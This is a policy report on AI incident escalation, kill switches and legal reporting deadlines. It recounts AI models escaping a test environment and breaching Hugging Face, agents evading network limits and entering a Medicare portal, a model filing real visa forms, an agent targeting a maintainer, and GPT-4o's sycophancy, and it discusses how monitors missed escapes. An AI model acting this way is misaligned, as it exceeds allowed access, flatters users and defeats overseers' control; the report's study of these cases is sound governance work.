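Comparing a jailbreak with what is already available elsewhere makes sense, since an emergency response does little good if any search engine provides the same information. But the comparison also lets weak safeguards at one company lower the urgency ratings at all the others. If a rival releases a model that will help with almost any attack, a jailbreak of a better-protected model adds less to what attackers can already do.

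The baseline is also commercially convenient. Anthropic drafted its scale after the US government intervened over a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), the company's own tests showed that many weaker models could do the same, which would mean a low capability gain on Anthropic's scale. The company may well be right about that case, but outsiders should be able to check a developer's claim that a flaw in its model adds nothing new.

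### Whether a level should set a deadline

Anthropic's draft does not set a response time for any level. Tom's Hardware's account of the Forum's framework and Kumari's in *Explained* do not mention response times either, although Kumari reports that the framework is meant to help organisations decide what to fix first. A developer could give CJS-4 the same priority as CJS-1 and still use the scale correctly.

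The history of software security is a reason to be cautious about setting deadlines by severity alone, such as one day for critical cases and a week for high ones. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and for years US federal agencies based their repair deadlines mainly on these scores. Resilient Cyber, whose author helped found a competing scoring project for AI, cites research showing that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, because the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is attacking the flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced the score-based deadlines with a decision procedure that takes such facts into account.

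A jailbreak's score leaves out what the model can access. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers could have the same score, because the developer rates the technique once for all deployers, even though their potential losses differ.

Deadlines based on level could still work for some steps. For example, a high rating could require a senior person to look at the case within hours, whatever the repair involves. But the rating is a poor basis for repair deadlines, particularly under the CJS draft, where the lack of a quick repair is a reason to raise the level. The most severe cases would then have the shortest deadlines and be the least likely to meet them.

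### The Hugging Face incident

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities. They compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the European AI Office.

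When a set of models broke into another company, Californian officials said the incident fell below their reporting threshold. The wording of SB 53, the state's main law on dangerous AI, makes this plausible, because three of the four events on its list require deaths, injuries or enormous damage, and the fourth, which covers deception, excludes tests designed to provoke it.

Commentators disagree about whether the EU required a report. Herbosch argues that it did, while Hennis (2026) takes the other side in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. According to act legal's summary, the reportable events for general-purpose models include serious cybersecurity breaches such as cyberattacks, which favours Herbosch. Specialists can't agree about such a prominent case, so a company lawyer with two days to decide will have a hard time.

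Future incidents could more easily escape the EU's rules, because the definition of a serious incident depends on what the failure led to. If the same models had left the test environment and Hugging Face's defences had stopped them, OpenAI's containment would have failed in the same way, but there would have been no breach and quite possibly no duty to report. Whether regulators heard about the failure would then depend on the victim's security. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) gives a real example of a case below the serious-incident threshold, an incident at OpenAI involving a wiki.

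GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The main drawback is the number of reports this would create. The Commission defends its narrow reading of fundamental-rights breaches by saying that authorities would otherwise receive information that calls for no action. That concern is reasonable for millions of small errors, but less so for escapes from a test environment, which should be rare. A short form with a longer deadline would probably be enough for escapes.

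GovAI also wants more reliable attribution, meaning ways to tell whose AI agent did something. In one incident that Gomez and colleagues examined, a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. An awareness trigger can't start a developer's time limit if the developer never learns that the model was its own.

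### When to involve other countries

A report to one authority may not be enough if a danger spreads across borders. Gomez and colleagues propose criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. Assessors go through them in order:

1. AI must have been a cause of the incident, at a stated level of confidence. Otherwise they discard the case.
2. No existing law may exclude the area, as some do for military uses. Otherwise they discard the case.
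3. Some events go straight to escalation even if nobody has been hurt: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control.
4. Incidents with the same root cause count together.
5. The harm must belong to a recognised category, and assessors rate its severity on a scale whose top two levels are severe and catastrophic.
6. Assessors ask whether containing the incident requires several countries to work together.
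7. They ask whether permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. They look for near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems or countries.

An incident escalates if it meets the third criterion, or if it is at least severe and needs cross-border containment. Lesser cases that still reveal a wider danger lead to an "alert", a call for information or support, and assessors discard the rest.

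The third criterion borrows from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. Gomez and colleagues justify acting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when no one party can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may know that a thief has copied its model but not what the thief does with it. The criterion on loss of control would apparently have led to immediate escalation of the Hugging Face incident, which came after their analysis.

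The team applied the criteria to ten incidents and rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, and less well for harms that add up over many users. The team reports that the deepfake and psychological-harm cases both got past the severity test because of grouping, but also that neither reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm. The outcome seems to have depended on the judgement of the assessors, who had also designed the criteria. A trial with outside assessors, which Gomez and colleagues recommend, would be a better test.

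In one of the discarded cases, OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company did not alert the authorities. The criteria rejected the case at the first step because the AI had not caused the shooting. That may be right for international coordination, but a company that applied the same filter to its incoming reports would set aside a warning of murder because its product had not caused the danger. Triage should consider the danger to people before considering what caused it.

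## Escalating a case inside the developer

In the hospital example, the head of safety took eight days to decide and the engineers took two to switch off the dosing feature, so a faster decision would have helped much more than faster engineers. To decide faster, the developer has to get the case to the right person early, with enough evidence, and needs a rule for what happens if that person doesn't answer.

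### OpenAI's path from first report to final decision

OpenAI describes its escalation path in several documents with different purposes. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers the first steps. A case can start with automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or a news story. Staff follow an internal plan to decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. A response team then looks for the cause and the extent of the harm, and contains the problem if necessary. The public description sets no time limits for these steps and doesn't name the official who can withdraw a model.

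OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes the highest levels of escalation. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms, studies the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Leadership can decide without waiting for the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

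| Step | Who decides | Evidence | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a report | Staff following the internal plan | Whether it is an incident, and how severe | No published rule |
| Urgent alert from research monitoring | Safety, security and research teams | Proof that the alert is false | Teams should pause the activity after 30 minutes |
| Expert recommendation | Safety Advisory Group | Reports on the model's abilities and safeguards | The leadership can decide without it |
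| Final decision | Chief executive or delegate | The group's recommendation | No published rule |
| Oversight | Board and its committee | Reports from the leadership | The decision stands |

For a severe risk that develops quickly, OpenAI's staff can ask the Safety Advisory Group for a fast track, and the group's chair should arrange any immediate response with the leadership. The fast track has no time limit. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The company says that the advisory group "may" review the results, so it is unclear which cases the group sees.

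The advisory group's framework also covers only a few dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The pharmacist's report involves none of these, so it would presumably go through the internal incident plan. An outsider can't tell from the public documents who would decide to switch off the dosing feature.

### The time to decide and the time to stop

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. A stop order cancels the number, and the model produces nothing more for that job. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent answers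 from Control Room for a short time to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, after someone has noticed a problem and decided that it is real. For research, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out two earlier periods. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If every step took the full time allowed, the model would run for about an hour after the first warning sign, and the stop itself would take about 1% of that time.

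In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. An automatic stop had failed and staff had to halt the run by hand, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI's Control Room system should prevent that failure, but it can't make a reviewer decide faster. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses the system or how many stops were false alarms.

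Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the teams should pause an activity if they can't prove that it is harmless, even without proof that it is dangerous. The same rule should apply if they are asleep, but OpenAI says only that it "expects" a pause and describes no mechanism to enforce one.

Neither the 30-minute rule nor Control Room covers a product that customers are using. OpenAI has separate tools for taking down its public models, and Raj's account gives no time for them. There are good reasons to treat internal research and deployed products differently. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests, and researchers lose an afternoon. A hospital system with the same design would cut off every ward whenever one central server failed. And if a developer paused a feature whenever it couldn't disprove a complaint within half an hour, anyone could shut down a competitor's product by emailing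 a plausible complaint. A developer could still apply the 30-minute rule to its most urgent cases, provided that staff can limit the pause to one feature and quickly undo it.

### What a decision-maker needs to know

OpenAI requires a safety case for each research job in which models act as agents. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In the September incident, the safety case assumed that the agent couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The agent did reach the internet, so the argument no longer held, regardless of what the agent had done there. This made the decision simpler, because staff only had to check whether an assumption was still true and didn't have to estimate the harm.

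The same idea could work for products. For models covered by its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. A developer could turn those conditions into a list of reasons to escalate. The safety case for the dosing assistant might assume that it always reads weights in the unit the hospital uses. A single reproduced unit error would then be enough to send the pharmacist's report to the head of safety, even if no child had been hurt.

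Larger restrictions should probably require more evidence. To switch off one feature for a day, a duty officer might need the pharmacist's exact input, the software version and one reproduction of the error. To withdraw the whole assistant, the head of safety would also want to know how many hospitals use it, what they would use instead and whether a smaller restriction would work. The developer shouldn't demand this additional information before switching off the feature.

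### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the US government

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also reserved major safety decisions for senior people. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the final decision about a model's safeguards to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. It also committed the company to emergency exercises, including one on restricting access to a deployed model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 sent plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities to internal councils for approval.

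Frontier AI safety policies mostly address the discovery of worrying capabilities rather than customer complaints. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, lists commitments to halt development if such capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. A company usually learns about capabilities from its own scheduled tests. Its safety councils and officers may be able to handle an urgent report from a hospital, but a policy built around scheduled tests doesn't specify whom the first responder should call on a Sunday.

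The US government has been trying to fit AI into the emergency procedures that organisations already use for cyberattacks. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation from the standards agency NIST, quotes a federal plan for NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and response frameworks cover AI. Its subtitle, "Sketching the Problem Space", suggests that this work was still at an early stage in May. The same month, CISA (2026), with the National Security Agency and partners in four other countries, released guidance for organisations that adopt AI agents.

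Building on cybersecurity procedures makes sense, since many companies already have staff on call and a habit of writing down who decides. But a security team looks for an intruder, and the pharmacist's report doesn't involve one. Unless the procedures also cover harmful mistakes, the team could correctly conclude that nobody has broken in and close the case.

### Options short of withdrawal

A decision-maker who can only withdraw a model or leave it alone will often leave it alone. In 2023, before most companies had published anything on the subject, O'Brien and colleagues listed the steps in between and called them "deployment corrections". Their five groups apply to the hospital example as follows.

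| Correction | What staff can do | In the hospital example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block some users, or keep only approved ones | Block the children's wards | The developer may not know who uses a customer's product |
| Limits on volume | Cap the number of requests or users | Allow fewer dose calculations per hour | The remaining answers are as wrong as before |
| Limits on features | Filter answers, or stop the model from acting by itself | Switch off dosing | A filter can miss cases |
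| Limits on purpose | Forbid high-stakes uses | Forbid use for children's doses | Customers have to obey |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, or even delete it | Withdraw the assistant | Every customer loses it |

Rolling back to an older version falls somewhere between the last two groups of limits and a full shutdown, and it helps only if the older version doesn't have the same fault. Engineers can check this quickly by giving the old version the pharmacist's exact question several times. If it also confuses pounds with kilograms, rolling back would disrupt every customer without fixing the fault.

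Which correction works depends on whether there is an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose filters fail because criminals have used a leaked rival model to design ways around them. The company considers keeping the service open to trusted customers, but the criminals could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. A narrow restriction is much more likely to hold when the problem is a dosing error, because nobody is trying to get around it.

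The paper recommends automatic restrictions when a failure spreads too fast for people to react, and manual ones when the choice needs careful thought. It also recommends one clear owner for the whole process. That could be the company's trust and safety staff or a security operations centre, which typically works around the clock.

OpenAI's advisory group tries to recommend the most targeted and least disruptive measures that still reduce the risk. This is sensible for a final decision, but a precise restriction takes time to design. In an urgent case it may be better to start with a broad restriction and narrow it. The developer in the example could switch off dosing for everyone on day 1, then restore it on day 3 for hospitals that record all weights in kilograms.

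Withdrawing a model also gets harder with time. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that other businesses have built into their products.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The updated model agreed with users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives enough dates to reconstruct the company's response.

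| Date in 2025 | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Some expert testers say the model feels slightly off | First doubt |
| 24–25 April (Thursday and Friday) | OpenAI releases the update to users | Exposure begins |
| 27 April (Sunday) | After two days of monitoring, staff see that the behaviour is unacceptable | Noticed |
| Late on 27 April | Staff change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation | Partial fix |
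| 28 April (Monday) | Staff begin to restore the previous version | Full rollback decided |
| About 29 April | The rollback finishes after roughly 24 hours | Fixed |

Once staff recognised the problem, they acted quickly. They made a partial repair the same night, on a weekend, and ordered the full rollback before the partial repair had proved insufficient. The rollback took about a day because engineers had to keep the service stable while they replaced the model. It could not be expected to take 35 seconds, because restoring an old version for hundreds of millions of people is a much bigger job than stopping one research experiment.

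The delay that mattered came before release. OpenAI had no tests for flattery in its release process, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The testers had only a vague feeling that something was wrong, and the company went with the trial results.

The numbers were misleading because people tend to enjoy flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem, so favourable reactions were weak evidence that the model was safe. A reviewer who had looked only at user satisfaction over that weekend could have closed the case.

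OpenAI concluded that launching was the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update, which it had expected to be subtle. A customer who doesn't know that the model has changed may blame their own software for a new fault and never report it.

When a tester is uneasy about a release but the concern doesn't justify cancelling it, the developer could open a case before launch. The case would have a named owner, a specific question (such as "Does the system agree with users who are plainly wrong?") and a date for the answer. The first complaints after release would then go to someone already looking for the problem.

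### No deputy on call

An escalation path often ends with one person, who may be unavailable when they are needed. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an engineer confirms a dosing error at 7 p.m. on a Friday. Only the head of product safety can switch off a feature for all customers, and she is on a ten-hour flight. The engineer sends an email, and no one acts until Saturday morning.

Suppose each senior official fails to answer one urgent call in ten within ten minutes. Adding a deputy cuts the share that neither answers to about 1%, as long as the two aren't unavailable for the same reason, such as attending the same conference. A good procedure passes an unanswered call to the next official automatically. If nobody answers after the second or third attempt, the engineer on duty can apply a restriction from a list that the head of safety has approved in advance.

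Paging several teams at once, as OpenAI does, makes it less likely that everyone is away. But each team may assume that another is handling the alert, so one person should be responsible for the decision from the moment the page goes out.

Regular drills would reveal most of these gaps. OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in its 2025 framework and shifted its focus to continuous testing of its safeguards. That testing is valuable, but it won't reveal that the only person who can switch off the product is unreachable.

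### A product owner who can veto

The manager responsible for a product knows best how a restriction would harm the product, and also has the most to lose from it. If the procedure requires that manager's agreement, the case can stall without a formal refusal, for example through repeated requests for more data, meetings and reviews.

OpenAI's rule against filibustering prevents its advisory group from blocking an urgent restriction by delaying the decision. But the rule is just as useful to leaders who want to keep a model running against the group's advice. The chief executive is responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety, and the leadership appoints the group's members and chair.

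The main check inside OpenAI is its board. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes the board's four-person safety committee, led by Kolter, a computer science professor, which can halt releases or delay them until the company has taken certain precautions. The chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in 2024. Kolter declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, so outsiders have no record to judge it by. Its known powers also apply more to releases than to models already in use, and a board committee may be too slow to deal with problems in those models.

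The product owner should act as a witness, telling the decision-maker which users depend on the feature and what they could use instead. The owner should be able to appeal, but the restriction should stay in force during the appeal. The owner shouldn't be able to lift it alone, even if a junior engineer was allowed to impose it, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart.

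### A level skipped because the case looks minor

The first responder usually has the least information but makes the decision with the greatest effect, which is whether anyone else sees the case. In the September incident at OpenAI, according to Mediafax, the company found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitoring had rated some of them as less severe than it should have. Some assessments treated an agent's failure to find the information it was looking for as a sign that it hadn't got out, although it had already sent requests to outside services. The important fact was that the barrier had failed, whether or not the agent found anything.

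The pharmacist's report could be mishandled in the same way. A support agent might decide that a hospital had entered the wrong unit and reply with a link to the manual. The reply could be entirely accurate, but the case would never get a severity level because the agent would have filed it as a question about how to use the product.

Developers can let any responder escalate a case without permission, and require a second person's agreement before anyone closes a report that mentions an injury, a medicine or a failed safeguard. This takes less effort than sending every complaint to the head of safety, which would make the important ones hard to find. Staff should also reopen a random sample of closed cases each month. On 11 August 2026, during a later review of its models' activity, OpenAI identified an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health portal that had happened 54 days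 earlier, on 18 June.

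## Notifying the authorities

A developer that concludes a case is serious may also have to report it to an authority. The first report can be due within 24 hours or within 15 days, depending on the law and the kind of harm. Some rules then require regular updates, while others let the developer decide whether to send any.

### The time limits compared

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened the online portal where large developers must register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Both laws cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU postponed other parts of its AI Act but kept the original date for the duty to report incidents involving the most advanced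 general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Developers that follow the Code of Practice use its timetable.

Two bills in Congress would add a federal time limit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), written by Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has shorter limits. The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

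| Rule | Who reports | Recipient | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | A complete report if the first was incomplete, with no date set |
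| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, if they follow the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | Every four weeks until resolution, then a final report within 60 days |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional amended report |
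| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional amended report |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Commerce Department, which tells Congress within 48 hours if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Required when important new information appears |
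| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Developers of frontier models | Commerce Department; police if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional amended report |
| White House demand | AI developers | Federal officials | "Immediately" | None stated |

A "widespread infringement" is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

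The 24-hour limits apply only while danger is still present. If a frontier model contributes to a fatal accident and the developer has already made a repeat impossible, the developer has 15 days to report under Counsel Stack's copy of the Californian statute and 10 days under the EU Code, as for any death. A summary of the statute in the National Law Review gives 24 hours for any incident that "involves death or serious bodily injury", but the statute sets that limit only for an imminent risk. A developer that followed the summary would still report in time.

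The urgent notice goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police, rather than to the Office of Emergency Services. The statute doesn't clearly excuse the developer from reporting to the Office as well, so a careful developer would notify both.

The White House's limit, "immediately", is the shortest in the table and the hardest to check. The task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reports only some days after making the demand. China's 2023 rules on synthetic content are similarly hard to check because they call for "timely" reports to the internet regulator, according to the Future of Life Institute. Article 73 of the AI Act also uses the word "immediately" but sets a final deadline, so an authority can at least prove that a report was late.

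### Whether Article 73 applies yet

In September 2025 the European Commission expected Article 73 of the AI Act to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set out their developers' main obligations. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

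Article 73 is in a different chapter. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions that the Omnibus did not delay began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 73 therefore seems to be in force, but it binds only developers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. Probably nobody has to file an Article 73 report before December 2027. A regulator might argue that a hiring tool plainly on the Act's list is already high-risk, so a developer whose tool causes serious harm before then could reasonably report it anyway.

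Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems sold before December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. If that exemption covers incident reports, an employer could use an unchanged system for years without its developer having to report a failure. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

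None of this affects general-purpose models. A company that makes both a model and a product built on it may already have to report an incident involving the model to the AI Office, without having a similar duty for the product.

### Where the report goes next

Under Article 73, a developer reports separately to the authority of each country where the incident occurred. Under the Omnibus, reports about a high-risk system go to the AI Office instead if the company built the system on its own general-purpose model, or if the system is part of one of the largest online platforms or search engines. Reports about some systems built on a company's own model still go to national authorities, including systems in critical infrastructure and regulated products.

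The AI Office must then promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If a developer's hiring tool harms applicants in Poland and its representative is in Ireland, the new paragraph requires the AI Office to tell the Irish authority but not the Polish one. Officials may well tell Poland anyway, but a similar rule should require notifying the authority in the country where the harm happened.

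Officials in California and New York don't have to pass reports on. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. A report therefore doesn't by itself warn other customers of the same model, who depend on the developer to tell them or on an official who decides to act.

California and New York may each accept a federal report in place of their own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also requires the developer to send New York a copy at the same time. On timing alone, Moran's seven-day limit would meet the standard for substitution in California but not in New York, while the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would match New York's limit.

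Read literally, Moran's bill also sets no deadline for telling Congress about an ordinary first report. The Commerce Department must inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving a report about imminent or ongoing serious harm. A 30-day limit covers reports "submitted under paragraph (2)", which in that part of the bill means supplemental reports. The gap is probably a drafting error that a committee could easily correct.

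### A short notice first and a full report later

The Commission's stated aims for Article 73 include detecting risks early and holding companies accountable. To detect a risk early, an authority needs a report within days, but it can't hold anyone accountable without knowing the cause, which may take months to find. A single deadline would therefore give the authority either a poor explanation or a warning that arrives too late to use.

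The Code of Practice deals with this by splitting the content. According to act legal, the first report covers seven things:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the evidence of its involvement;
- the developer's response;
- anything the developer recommends that the authorities do.

The root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses, can wait. The developer records which information is still missing.

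In the hospital example, a first notice could be four sentences long: "The assistant read a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, and the child received an overdose. Engineers have reproduced the error. The developer doesn't yet know how many hospitals it affects. Until further notice, hospitals should check children's doses by hand." An authority could act on that the same afternoon. Nurses can check doses without knowing why the model made the error, how many doses were wrong or why testing missed it, so those details can wait for the final report.

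Early notice may also help preserve evidence. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues point out that information about what led to an incident is often scattered, and companies may have lost or overwritten it by the time they learn of the incident. They recommend keeping records before anything goes wrong. An authority notified within days can also tell the developer which logs to keep.

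The rules differ most in how they handle later reports. The Code requires updates every four weeks, so a missed report is noticeable, but four weeks is a long time in an emergency. After a two-day report about a power failure, the next one isn't due until about day 30, although engineers would probably learn most of what matters in the first week. Moran's bill sets no fixed interval and requires a supplement when important new information appears. The two approaches would work well together, with an update whenever the facts change and at least every four weeks.

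California and New York allow a developer to amend its report but don't require it to. Under these rules, a company that reports one injury and later learns of forty doesn't have to file a correction. This is a serious weakness in New York, where a report written within 72 hours is especially likely to need correcting.

Staged reporting also creates a small clerical problem. The Commission published its reporting form for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). act legal notes that the form has no clear field for marking a report as the first, an update or the last. An official with several reports on the same incident would have to work out their order from the contents.

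### One event under every rule

Suppose a developer that follows the Code of Practice learns of an event at 9:00 on Monday 4 January 2027. The event meets every threshold because the model took part in a cyberattack that irreversibly disrupted a power grid and killed someone, and other people are still in danger. The example assumes that learning of the event triggers every time limit. Limits in hours run from 9:00, while limits in days start the next day and end at midnight at the close of the last day.

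| Due | Rule | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 4 January, at once | White House demand | Federal officials |
| Tuesday 5 January, 9:00 | SB 53 and RAISE Act, imminent danger | Police or another suitable authority |
| Wednesday 6 January, midnight | Code, critical infrastructure | AI Office |
| Thursday 7 January, 9:00 | RAISE Act | New York's new office |
| Saturday 9 January, midnight | Code, cybersecurity breach | AI Office |
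| Monday 11 January, midnight | AI Incident Reporting Act, if in force | Commerce Department |
| Wednesday 13 January, midnight | AI Incident Reporting Act, if in force | Congress, at the latest |
| Thursday 14 January, midnight | Code, death | AI Office |
| Tuesday 19 January, midnight | SB 53; Code, other serious harm | Office of Emergency Services; AI Office |

The FRONTIER Act's reports would be due at the same times as New York's. If Article 73 already applied to the system, its three deadlines would be 6, 14 and 19 January. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would have to set a shorter deadline for an event as dangerous as this one, so 11 January is the latest possible date. Congress would be notified 48 hours after the department received the report.

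The developer could meet all the Code's limits by sending one report on Wednesday 6 January. The next updates would then be due by 3 February and 3 March. If engineers resolve the incident on Friday 12 March, the final report would be due by Tuesday 11 May, just over four months after the first call.

Midnight in Brussels is 3 p.m. in San Francisco, so a Californian team that planned to file on Wednesday evening would be late. A strict reader might also count the Code's two days as 48 hours, which would end at 9:00 on Wednesday. If a limit ends on a Saturday, the EU's general rules on time periods extend it to the next working day, but it isn't clear that they apply to a voluntary code. The safe course is to use the earlier time in each case.

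By Tuesday morning the developer must also know which police force or agency to call. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of company practices found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had a 24-hour communication protocol and named contacts in government agencies for specific risks, such as biological and cyber risks. The American companies may have similar unpublished arrangements. A contact list takes an afternoon to prepare in advance but could take most of the 24 hours to compile in an emergency.

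### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a health portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

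The government therefore waited at least 75 days. No limit that starts at discovery would have shortened the first 54 days, but the remaining three weeks or more are harder to excuse. Counting from 11 August, a 72-hour limit would have ended on 14 August, a seven-day limit on 18 August, and even California's 15-day limit on 26 August.

The rules in the first table probably would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The Medicare breach, like the one at Hugging Face, probably fell below the thresholds of the Californian and New York laws, whose reports normally go to state offices. Under the Code, reports go to European authorities, and under both bills in Congress they would go to the US federal government. A developer could comply with all of these and still not tell the government whose system its agent had entered. A better rule would also require the developer to notify, by the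 same deadline, the owner of any system its model had entered without permission.

### Anthropic's visa applications

Anthropic's case began with a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October, along with several other unintended actions by its models.

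No state law seems to have required that report, since nobody was hurt, but Moran's bill might have. It covers behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems, but exempts behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. Anthropic's test apparently had a different purpose, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply. However, a lawyer could argue that filling in a public web form isn't unauthorised access.

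Federal guidance from October fits the case better. The standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if this affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like such an incident. The guidance also offers channels for reporting near misses, which the two state laws leave out.

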